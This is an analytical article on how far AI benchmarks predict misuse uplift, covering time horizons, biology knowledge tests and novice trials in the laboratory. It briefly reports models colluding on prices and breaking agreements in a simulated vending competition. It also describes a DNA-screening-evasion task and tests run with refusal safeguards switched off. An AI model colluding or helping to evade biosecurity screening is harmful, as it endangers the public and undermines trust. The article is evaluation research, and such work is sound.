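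Equal multiples of the time horizon on METR's chart may not represent equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian used item response theory to estimate each task's difficulty from which models solved it, then compared that difficulty with how long the task takes humans. Difficulty hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks but rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that longer tasks, which until October went up to about 30 hours, may not follow the same trend.

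### Why a horizon can't identify the skill that improved

Repairing a fault in an unfamiliar accounting program, one of the sample tasks from the first section, takes several abilities. The model needs domain knowledge to see that a total is wrong, and tool use to run the program and read its output. It needs error recovery to notice that a repair has broken something else, and persistence to keep track, hours later, of which causes it has ruled out. It needs planning to decide what to check first and in what order to make changes. The model can lose the point by failing at any of these, and the scoring program records only that the repair didn't work.

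Different improvements can have the same effect on the score. For example, suppose an agent makes an error on 2% of its steps and repairs half of those errors, and any unrepaired error ruins the task. Its chance of ruining the task is then 1% per step, so it has a 50% chance of getting through about 69 steps. If an hour of human work corresponds to 10 steps, its horizon is about 6.9 hours.

| Agent | Errors per step | Errors repaired | Steps per hour of human work | 50% horizon |
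|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 50% | 10 | 6.9 hours |
| Knows the field or tools better | 1% | 50% | 10 | 13.8 hours |
| Recovers from errors better | 2% | 75% | 10 | 13.8 hours |
| Makes more efficient plans | 2% | 50% | 5 | 13.8 hours |

All three improvements double the horizon, but only one is in planning, and they could have very different effects on misuse. Software often reports errors within seconds, so an agent can get good at recovering by reading those reports. That skill may be of little use to someone whose materials have spoiled without any visible sign, like the baker with dead yeast.

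The available evidence doesn't single out planning as the main cause of longer horizons. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better logical reasoning and tool use. Some of that reasoning may well be planning, but the horizon doesn't measure how much. Marcus argues that much of the recent gain probably came from the software around the models, such as code interpreters and programs that check their work. If he is right, an attacker's uplift would depend on having similar software.

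Nguyen and Fithian also estimated a single ability for each model without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these abilities were almost identical to METR's published horizons. On these tasks, then, a horizon is close to a general ability score in units that people can understand. Naam cites a similar pattern for the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Among the models METR tested, about five extra points on the index went with a doubling of the 80% horizon. A model's horizon may therefore add little to its general score as a predictor of misuse uplift.

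### A simulated year of running a business

Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, built Vending-Bench to measure whether a model can stay coherent on very long tasks outside software engineering. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the second version, in which a model runs a vending machine business for one simulated year. The model manages stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers and pays daily fees. Some suppliers try to take advantage of it, and deliveries can arrive late. A run covers many millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and the score is the average of five runs.

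Blocksworld has no equivalent of a dishonest supplier. The model also can't finish its plan on the first day, because later orders depend on what customers buy. The score is an amount of money, so a model that makes a few poor decisions still gets partial credit. Andon Labs calculated that a good strategy could earn roughly $63,000 in the year.

In a version of the test that Andon Labs reported in August 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing machines and could email each other under pseudonyms. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The models began coordinating prices, but GPT-5.6 Sol soon sold below the minimum price it had suggested. The $11,182 isn't comparable with the $63,000 or with scores from the single-business version, because rivals can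 take each other's customers. A model's balance also depends on whether the others keep their agreements, which has little to do with its own planning.

Andon Labs put agents in charge of real vending businesses and reported in its *Safety Report August 2025* that they used tools effectively and handled small tasks well but struggled with long-term planning and general judgment. None made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in. The agents also tended to put pleasing customers ahead of making money. One offered credits at its happy-hour price, which amounted to taking a loan on terrible terms. These agents are now more than a year old, but a profit figure for a newer model would be just as hard to interpret, because it could be low if the model plans badly or if it is too generous.

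### Other fields and messier work

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, including self-driving and operating a computer. It found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A model with a 12-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of only about 7 minutes in a field where its horizon was 100 times shorter. A software horizon therefore can't simply be applied to biology, and even cyberattacks need their own estimates.

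In some fields, a horizon may not mean much. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR found only a weak correlation between human time and model success on video-understanding tasks, and that Mertens and colleagues found human time a poor predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A weak relationship would make β small in the formula. If β were 0.1 instead of the 0.405 recovered for Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon would be about 15,000 times as long as the 80% horizon, and neither would be a useful summary of the model's ability.

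Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than most work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of differences: a program can score every task, none involves working or competing with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few carry a severe penalty for mistakes. People attempting serious harm would often face limited resources and severe penalties for mistakes, and they might have to rely on others. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

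OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses internal company data to estimate that by October its agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. A logistic curve through the October success rates, plotted at the midpoint of each time range, crosses 50% at a little over two hours, far below a working week. Success also varied with the kind of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

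Naam estimates that the 80% horizon on real work, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Projections from METR's benchmark are 41 and 33 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR measures task length by timing professionals who are new to each project, and an expert might be up to ten times faster. Dividing the projections by ten would still leave them three to four times as long as Naam's estimates for real work. But Naam extrapolated the benchmark figures from general capability scores, so the size of the remaining gap is uncertain.

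Two recent tests used work that a program can't easily score. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the capabilities index. None of the models, including the two that lead the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. In its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. A user with good judgment could make up for some of these shortcomings, but a novice might not notice them.

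## What do knowledge and troubleshooting tests reveal about misuse?

Long-horizon agent benchmarks mostly involve software, so they provide little evidence about whether a model could help a novice notice and correct a mistake in biology. Developers mainly use question sets to test this. In a review for Epoch AI, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) examined eight companies' evaluations of biological risk. Question sets that a computer can mark made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The three most common sets were WMDP, LAB-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT).

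### Three question sets

WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a knowledge test. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes its first version, which had 4,157 four-option questions on biology, computer security and chemistry. Subject experts worked out how a model might help an attacker, then wrote questions about knowledge that is close to the dangerous material but not itself sensitive. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

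Li and colleagues removed 122 biology questions that seemed too sensitive from WMDP and kept them as a private test. Two open models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, so WMDP seems to be a fair stand-in for more dangerous knowledge. But it doesn't test whether a model can use what it knows. Li and colleagues think a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but one with a high score may still be unable to combine its knowledge into the right sequence of steps. That ability is close to planning, so if they are right, a planning score could add information that a knowledge score doesn't provide.

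"The WMDP Benchmark" also tests a way of removing hazardous knowledge from a trained model. The method cut one model's score on the biology questions from 76.3% to 30.9%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, while the model's score on a broad academic exam fell only from 72.9% to 69.0%. Knowledge and general ability usually rise together, but a developer can evidently remove hazardous knowledge and leave general ability mostly intact. Anyone who judged the treated model by its general ability, or probably by its planning, would overestimate its knowledge of dangerous biology. In a smaller model, however, the treatment also removed a lot of introductory knowledge of virology and computer security.

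LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, covers everyday biology research, such as reading figures, searching databases and working with DNA sequences. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) describes LAB-Bench's ProtocolQA section as an early troubleshooting test. The question writers put an error into a laboratory procedure and asked how to fix the result. Ho and Berg doubt that planted errors resemble real ones and point out that an attacker could look up the correct procedure.

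VCT is closer to the problems people face in the lab. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), 57 virologists helped develop the test's 322 questions, many of them based on difficulties in their own experiments. Some questions include images, and the writers tried to make the answers hard to find with a search engine. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the test, left out overtly hazardous material. Ho and Berg consider VCT much more informative about real risk than the other two because it targets tacit knowledge, although a written test can only cover the part that people can put into words or pictures.

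| Test | Question format | Experts' average | Model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | Choose one of four answers | 60% | About 87% (o1) |
| ProtocolQA | Choose one answer | 79% | 78% (o3) |
| VCT | Select every true statement | 22% | About 54% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |

AI Frontiers reported the WMDP and ProtocolQA figures in April 2025, and the VCT score comes from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). The experts' 22% looks poor partly because of how VCT awards points. Each question has 4 to 10 statements, and the test-taker has to identify all the true ones, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026).

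The large gap between the experts and GPT-5.6 Sol could come from a much smaller gap in how often they are right about a single statement. If a question has six statements and the judgements are independent, a virologist who is right about each statement 78% of the time gets all six right only 22% of the time (0.78⁶). Someone who is right 90% of the time gets all six right 53% of the time. The experts also had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and couldn't ask colleagues for help, which they could do in a real laboratory.

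### Where scores still separate models

Ho and Berg judged WMDP and LAB-Bench largely saturated by June 2025, meaning that top models scored too high for the tests to separate them. Laurent and colleagues responded with a harder version of LAB-Bench that has longer procedures and mostly requires models to write their own answers instead of choosing from a list. Accuracy fell by 26% to 46%, depending on the model and the type of task, so high scores on the old questions evidently didn't mean that models had mastered the work those questions represented.

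Saturation can also affect only some of the questions in a test. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) counts a question as saturated when the three strongest reference models of a half-year period all answer it correctly on the first attempt. Item response theory, the method Huang and colleagues used on planning questions, shows why such questions are nearly useless for comparing strong models. In its simplest version, two models with abilities of 3 and 4 have a 95% and a 98% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0, a gap of 3 percentage points. On a question of difficulty 3.5, their chances are 38% and 62%, a gap of 24 points.

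*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues at RAND, 2026) applies item response theory to biology benchmarks to identify what models can do now that they couldn't before. Many tasks no longer provide useful information, but some still distinguish between models. Recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that are, in theory, relevant to real-world risks.

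An average over all tasks can hide such gains. If 80 of a benchmark's 100 tasks are saturated, and a new model solves 12 of the remaining 20 where its predecessor solved 4, the overall score rises only from 84% to 92%, although the score on the informative tasks has tripled. However, the link between these difficult tasks and real-world risk is theoretical, so the analysis can show where the model improved but not how much uplift the improvement provides.

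SecureBio's tests also show uneven gains, with GPT-5.6 Sol improving on GPT-5.5 more in specialist knowledge than in troubleshooting virology experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54% on VCT, only slightly above the 52.0% that SecureBio recorded for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5. On World-Class Bio, which tests rare specialist knowledge through written answers, it scored 68%, about nine points more than GPT-5.5.

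### What is lost between the model and the user

A model's correct answer helps an attacker only if the attacker can get it out of the model and recognise that it is correct. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 57 people who had little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered questions from six tests: VCT, three related SecureBio tests, LAB-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult academic test. They alternated between using AI models and using only the internet. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. Each worked under only one of these conditions, and most did a single longer task, either from SecureBio's ABC-Bench or from a virology design exercise.

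Participants with AI access could compare answers from several models, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The study used eight benchmarks, including ABC-Bench and the design exercise, and novices with AI access did better than the controls on seven.

Novices with models had an accuracy of just over 17%, compared with about 5% for the controls. That is roughly 3.5 times as high, or a difference of 12 percentage points. The headline result describes them as 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds, not of accuracy. The trial measured uplift in answering benchmark questions, so it can't show whether the participants could have done anything with their answers.

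On VCT, the controls scored 5.1%, novices with models 27.7% and experts without AI 22.2%. Models alone scored higher than all three groups. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page that tracks published scores, lists 44% for o3, 38% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 37% for o4-mini. If the novices had submitted o3's answers, they would have gained about 39 points over the controls. They gained 23, so they missed about two-fifths of the possible improvement. Measured against o4-mini, they missed a little under a third. Both fractions are rough because the models' scores come from separate test runs.

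| Test | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| VCT | 27.7% | 37% to 44% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% (best) |

The gap between a model's score and its users' scores varies too much for any fixed adjustment to convert one into the other. Novices using the models scored slightly more than half as high as the models alone on the molecular biology test, but no lower on average on the human pathogen test.

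On Humanity's Last Exam, the novices beat even the best model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people add most on open-ended problems, but the result could have simpler explanations. Some participants found questions from this exam online, so the team stopped collecting data on it early. Participants could also search the web and use Google's research tool, while the models working alone had to answer from a single prompt.

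The novices' main difficulty seems to have been deciding what to trust, which a planning score doesn't measure. About 83% tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, so some participants probably replaced right answers with wrong ones after checking. Confidence was also a poor guide, since participants with models averaged about 45% when they were completely sure.

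The virology design exercise was the one benchmark without uplift. Novices with models scored 53.4% and controls 58.2%, a difference that could easily be chance. All participants had received the published paper that the exercise was based on, so the controls didn't have to find it. If that explains the result, much of a model's help with such a task is in finding the right source. But the participants' instructions accidentally left out a required section, and some models refused to help, so the result is weak evidence.

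Six of the eight benchmarks also relied on the same ten people. Some participants had experience testing language models or writing prompts, which may have helped them get more out of the models than an ordinary novice would.

### Biology work that a computer can check

Most of these tests require answers rather than finished work. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) is closer to a long-horizon agent benchmark. One of its tasks produced the trial's largest difference (77.8% with models and 16.7% without). Models get programming tools and three tasks. In fragment design, the model designs short pieces of DNA that will join into a required sequence. In robot programming, it writes the code for a laboratory robot to join such pieces. In screening evasion, it tries to design pieces that DNA suppliers' safety checks would miss. Software marks the results and gives partial credit.

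Liu and colleagues ran eight models ten times on each task. For comparison, they recruited biologists with doctorates or equivalent experience, who spent a total of 175 hours on the tasks. The table shows three models that refused few or no tasks.

| Task | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Experts' average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment design | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.33 |
| Robot programming | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
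| Screening evasion | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.22 |

All three models were weakest on screening evasion. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a published procedure, which leaves the model to work out its own approach, whereas papers and manuals explain how to do the other two tasks. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* adds that models beat experts most clearly when the work is well documented and centred on code. Both conditions can hold whether a task has many steps or few, so a model's ability to plan long sequences of steps may be a poor guide to which biology tasks it can do.

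The comparison also favors the models. They most consistently outperformed the biologists at coding, but biologists would normally use a dedicated design tool or work by hand instead of writing a program. Some of the experts' errors were programming errors, so the models' higher scores partly reflect that they write better code than biologists do.

Multiplying the three scores doesn't give a reliable estimate of how well a model would do on the whole chain. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the product is 0.94 × 1.00 × 0.78, or 0.73, but the 0.78 includes partial credit, so it isn't a 78% chance of success. A design that meets most of its requirements can still be useless. The tasks also cover only a small part of the work that an attack would involve.

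Liu and colleagues tested the robot task in a real laboratory with o4-mini-high, an OpenAI model from 2025, and a commercial kit. A human assistant set up the equipment and passed on error messages, and the model rewrote its program until it ran. All three attempts produced the intended DNA. Three successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 30%, but the model still did better than it had in simulation. This is probably because it often didn't check its work thoroughly in simulation, whereas in the laboratory the assistant showed it every error that stopped the program from running. A user can therefore make a model more effective just by reporting what happened, and a test of the model alone wouldn't measure this.

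### When models refuse

A model that refuses a question usually scores zero on it, even if it could have answered correctly. Refusals can also affect harmless tests, as with Gemini 1.5 Pro's missing Mystery Blocksworld score. The problem is much larger in biology, because developers train models to avoid some of the subjects the biology tests cover.

In April 2026, SecureBio assessed two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biological content filter switched off. The later version refused no questions on VCT and outscored every expert who had taken the test. Refusals made it harder to compare with other models. Claude Opus 4 scored higher on the molecular biology test, but its score counted only the questions it answered, and it refused more than half of the test.

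Evaluators can count refusals as zero, which gives a raw score, or leave them out, which gives a corrected score. Both can misstate the model's ability. Suppose a model could answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, including 16 of the 40 most sensitive, but refuses those 40. It answers 44 of the other 60 correctly, so its raw score is 44% and its corrected score is 73%, while its actual ability is 60%. The corrected score would be accurate only if the refused questions were, on average, as hard for the model as the others.

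A model can also refuse a request and still help with it. GPT-5.5 at least partly refused 23% of the screening evasion attempts, but it usually still submitted a partly correct answer. Another SecureBio test, ABLE, divides a protein design project into one planning task and eight execution tasks. GPT-5.5 included a refusal in every run of the planning task, then often offered an alternative plan that met many of the original requirements. Excluding runs with refusals would leave none to score, even though a user would often have received much of a plan. Refusals therefore make the results of ABLE's only direct test of biology planning very hard to interpret.

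SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol with and without its trained tendency to refuse. The version representing the planned release refused the screening evasion task outright. The version without refusals set a new record on it, although the method it found would be inconvenient to use in practice. The first result is the relevant one for an attacker who can't get around the safeguards, while the second is closer to what a model could give someone who can. In the novice trial, 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty overcoming safeguards, but they used models from 2025.

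### Physical bottlenecks

None of the question sets requires anyone to handle materials. Ho and Berg note that sceptics could therefore still object that the evaluations as a whole don't cover the manual side of tacit knowledge or the need for well-equipped laboratories, which are expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed. If these are the real bottlenecks, a model could answer every VCT question correctly and still give a novice very little uplift.

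The reply is that the tests measure something an attacker needs anyway. An experiment that has failed for an unknown reason will probably fail again, however skilled the person repeating it. Ho and Berg also think the first objection somewhat overstates the importance of manual skill, because expert virologists don't seem to rank it far above other obstacles and some tacit knowledge isn't physical. As for infrastructure, many people already have access to laboratories. They conclude that the evaluations make AI-assisted weapons development plausible but don't give strong evidence that amateurs could do it.

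A commentary in AI Frontiers goes much further, arguing that only a few hundred virologists from top programmes have the relevant skills, so a model that gives those skills to hundreds of millions of people raises the risk by orders of magnitude. This equates access to a high-scoring model with having a virologist's skills. Novices in the trial outscored experts on VCT, but they still got almost three-quarters of the questions wrong and were not asked to carry out an experiment.

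Both sides could be partly right. Suppose a project succeeds only if a novice diagnoses a fault correctly and has the manual skill to fix it. Suppose also that a model raises the chance of a correct diagnosis from 5% to 28%, roughly the VCT scores in the trial, and that the chance of having the skill is 10%. If the two are independent, the chance of success rises from 0.5% to 2.8%. Because the novice usually lacks the skill, the gain is 2.3 percentage points instead of 23, but success is still 5.6 times as likely as before. If the novice has no chance of making the repair, the model's help doesn't make success any more likely.

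Ho and Berg consider a poor score on these tests a good sign that a model adds little risk, but they find a strong score highly ambiguous. A poor score is less reassuring if the user already has the knowledge and needs the model for something else, such as programming a robot. The leading models no longer score badly. GPT-5.6 Sol beat every expert on all four of SecureBio's knowledge tests, so a study of how much models like it help would have to include the physical work.

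## Did benchmark scores predict how novices performed in a laboratory?

Active Site, a research non-profit, ran an uplift trial with physical laboratory work in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 novices spent eight weeks on tasks that model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers chose AI models that had done well on VCT, ProtocolQA and a set of questions about assembling DNA. One of the models, OpenAI's o3, had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a METR (2026) post by Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial.

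Despite these scores, people with models did not finish the core tasks more often. Four of the 77 people with models finished them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). A later reanalysis found that many participants had already gone wrong at a step they could have done entirely on a computer, and that the models had often given them bad advice. Many people instead blamed the result on the difficulty of hands-on work, which none of the benchmarks covers.

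### Eight weeks of laboratory work

Most participants were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject, but nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours in all. Hong and colleagues set five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring an amount of RNA. The middle three were the core tasks, because someone building a virus would need all of them.

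Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions. They had a fully equipped laboratory and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being randomly assigned to a group. One group could use the internet and any model from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers. The other could use the internet with AI tools blocked, including AI summaries in search engines. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group had produced them.

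Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary of the trial, gives the success rates for each task:

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

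On the core tasks together, uplift was −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −10 to +7. The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where people with models succeeded about six days earlier and needed fewer attempts. If the models made no difference, a gap in success rates as large as the one for growing cells would arise about 6% of the time. The gap was wider among people who attended at least 35 sessions, where 80% of those with models succeeded, against 63% of those without. Hong and colleagues didn't adjust for testing several tasks at once, so the result for growing cells could still be due to chance.

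People with models did better on four of the five tasks, but not on the core tasks together. The percentages imply that 14 people with models produced the virus, but only 4 of them had also assembled the DNA. In the control group, 9 people produced the virus, and 5 of them had assembled the DNA. A person could succeed at one task and fail at the other because the trial supplied the DNA for the virus task. The numbers are very small, but they suggest that DNA assembly cancelled out whatever help the models gave on the other tasks.

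Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the five tasks in a statistical analysis designed after the trial. They estimate that access to models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices could complete a task with the internet alone, about 28% would complete it with models, but the true figure could plausibly be from 15% to 52%. They estimate a probability of about 86% that access to models increases the success rate.

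The model group also made more partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate than the comparison group on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the steps are sequential and each one counts the same people. A separate analysis of how far each person got estimated an 81% to 96% probability that models helped, depending on the task. People who got further in eight weeks might well have finished in twelve, but the trial ended too early to check.

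### What the forecasters expected

While the trial was under way, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict its results. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the median predictions for completing all three core tasks. Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate forecasts.

| Forecasters | Internet only | With models |
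|---|---|---|
| All 77 | 12% | 27% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The other 30 forecasters were biosecurity experts, whose medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. Every group expected the models to help, but the virologists were wrong mainly about how hard the tasks were. They expected 30% of novices to succeed with the internet alone and only 40% with models, an increase by a factor of about 1.3, compared with the superforecasters' 2. Someone who judged the models perfectly could still have forecast the result badly by misjudging how hard the tasks were, and a benchmark that tests only the model provides no information about p0.

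Hong and colleagues made a similar mistake when they planned the trial. They expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the model group to finish, and with about 75 people per group they would have had a 90% chance of detecting that difference. The actual control rate was 6.6%, which left them with a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (to about 17%). Detecting the doubling 80% of the time would take about 400 people per group.

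The trial is therefore compatible with modest uplift, and even with success rates twice as high, but it is much harder to reconcile with the forecasts. The forecasts' overall medians are 15 points apart, well above the +7 at the top of the trial's confidence interval. Anyone who inferred from the benchmark scores that mid-2025 models would let a large share of novices do this work within eight weeks was wrong.

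### Where the DNA assembly went wrong

To assemble the DNA, participants had to choose the right components from a small set, choose a method that would join them, and then join them in the laboratory. According to the original records, 60 people in the model group requested materials, 56 of them requested the correct ones, and 12 of those made the correct DNA. On those figures, 44 people failed after getting the right materials, which would make hands-on skill by far the largest obstacle.

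In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers at SecureBio and RAND, published a reanalysis titled *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* It explains that many of the 56 had requested several components, only some of which were correct. The reanalysis used laboratory notebooks to find out what each person had used in their last attempt. Of the 60 people, 27 used the wrong components, and another 4 had the right components but used the wrong method. The remaining 29 could have succeeded in the laboratory, and 12 of them did.

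Of the 60 people, 31 chose an approach that could not have worked, and all of them failed. The other 29 chose a workable approach; 17 failed and 12 (41%) made the correct DNA. If correct advice had led all 60 to a workable approach and they had succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have made the correct DNA. That would be 32% of the model group instead of 16%, and well above the control group's 18%.

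Twenty-five is an optimistic bound for those 60 people. The 29 who chose correctly were probably more careful or more able than the 31 who didn't, and so probably better at laboratory work too. If the other 31 had succeeded half as often as the 29 when given correct advice, the total would be about 18. Correct advice also helps only if the person recognises and follows it, and someone who had already spent weeks on a wrong approach might have run out of time.

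Doubling the successes in DNA assembly would have had a smaller effect on the trial's main result. Only 14 of the 77 people with access to models (18%) produced the virus, so no more than that could have completed all three core tasks. If the number completing all three had risen in proportion to successes in DNA assembly, it would have gone from 4 to about 8, or 11%. That would be 4 points above the control group, far less than the forecasters expected.

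Hong and colleagues found that people with models requested their first materials sooner, but both groups requested the correct materials at similar rates, so the wrong choices don't show that the models made people worse at choosing. If a model gives wrong advice to someone who would have made the wrong choice anyway, uplift is zero, and the person may fail sooner. However, the original records counted requests too generously, so the groups could still have differed in which components they used.

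### Which skill failed

The reanalysis makes it possible to ask what stopped people at each point and whether any existing benchmark would have predicted it. The counts come from Rodriguez and colleagues, but the likely causes are partly a matter of judgement.

| Stage of DNA assembly | People remaining | Lost at this stage | Likely causes | Closest existing test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started in the model group | 77 | – | – | – |
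| Requested materials | 60 | 17 | Dropping out, slow start, poor use of time | None |
| Used the right components | 33 | 27 | Sequence analysis, questioning the model | DNA assembly questions, ABC-Bench |
| Also used the right method | 29 | 4 | Knowledge, planning | ProtocolQA |
| Made the correct DNA | 12 | 17 | Manual skill, troubleshooting, lack of time | VCT, for troubleshooting only |

The models may have had little to do with why 17 people never requested materials. Thirteen people in the model group left early or missed too many sessions, which could account for most of the 17. Others may have spent their time on other tasks, since participants could work on several at once. Someone who organised the eight weeks badly could also have failed to request materials, and a model that was good at scheduling might have helped. A planning puzzle tests a related skill, but it doesn't test whether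 a person asks for a schedule or keeps to it.

**Choosing components.** More people failed at this step than at any other. It needed no laboratory skill, and the failures don't seem to have come from poor planning. Each product needed two components from a set of 17, so there were only 136 possible pairs, and a simple program could check them all once someone had written down the rules for what fits together. The difficulty was reading long DNA sequences correctly and working out which ones were compatible. Hong and colleagues found that the models often produced incorrect sequences. Joe Torres, another senior author, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (2026) that the models quickly gave answers that looked plausible but were wrong.

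The models gave poor advice on assembling DNA, where the benchmarks should have been most useful. Hong and colleagues had selected the models partly for their scores on questions about this kind of work. The format of the questions may be one reason. Laurent and colleagues attribute the lower scores on their harder questions partly to models having to find information or work from files, as a model would have to do when helping a participant with a set of DNA sequences. Accuracy on self-contained questions may therefore have overstated what the models could do with the messier material that participants gave them.

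The software around the model probably mattered too. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the models in the trial, scored 0.96 on the fragment design task in ABC-Bench, where Liu and colleagues gave it programming tools. That task differs in that it involves designing pieces of DNA instead of choosing from existing ones, but it is similar enough to suggest that a user who had Sonnet 4 write and run a program might have done much better than one who pasted sequences into a chat.

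**Prompt quality.** Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models performed much worse on low-quality prompts than 2026 models do. VCT and ProtocolQA can't reveal this weakness because experts write their questions in precise technical terms. Models from the mid-2025 generation helped novices a lot on VCT in the question-answering trial described earlier, but those novices started with a complete question. In a laboratory, novices have to notice that something is wrong, decide which details matter and write the question themselves.

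Using the models more didn't seem to help. Use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens per person, and heavier users were not clearly more successful at growing cells, the only task with enough successes for this analysis. This comparison is hard to interpret because people who are struggling may ask for more help. Forty percent of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might help a model diagnose a problem. Between the second week and the eighth, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without models became more convinced that models would have helped.

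Choosing the method is the step in DNA assembly most like a planning puzzle, because the method has to suit the components, just as a Blocksworld action requires certain facts to be true. Even if poor planning caused all four failures at this step, it caused far fewer failures than the choice of components did. The models had some planning ability, though better planners are available today. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 161 of the 360 competition-level puzzles. But participants could switch freely between models, so the trial produced one result for all of them and can't show whether the better planners gave more uplift.

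Up to 17 people failed in the laboratory even though they had components and a method that could have worked. They may have handled the materials badly, misdiagnosed an earlier failure or run out of time. Of these possible causes, the benchmarks cover only misdiagnosis, and they test diagnosis only in writing.

### The tacit knowledge dispute

Before the reanalysis, some people saw the trial as strong support for the tacit knowledge explanation. Hong and colleagues suggested that benchmarks miss hands-on skills that people learn better by watching someone else. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single model. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who recorded oral histories of Cold War bioweapons programmes, told Hindustan Times that a user who needs a model's help can't tell when its advice is bad.

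In October 2026, SecureBio published a reply to this line of argument. Jia, Bostock and Mak, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object that the term covers everything from handling a basic instrument to judgement that takes a career to develop. They separate the skills by how long a novice needs to learn them:

- Basic manual techniques take days with supervision or weeks without it.
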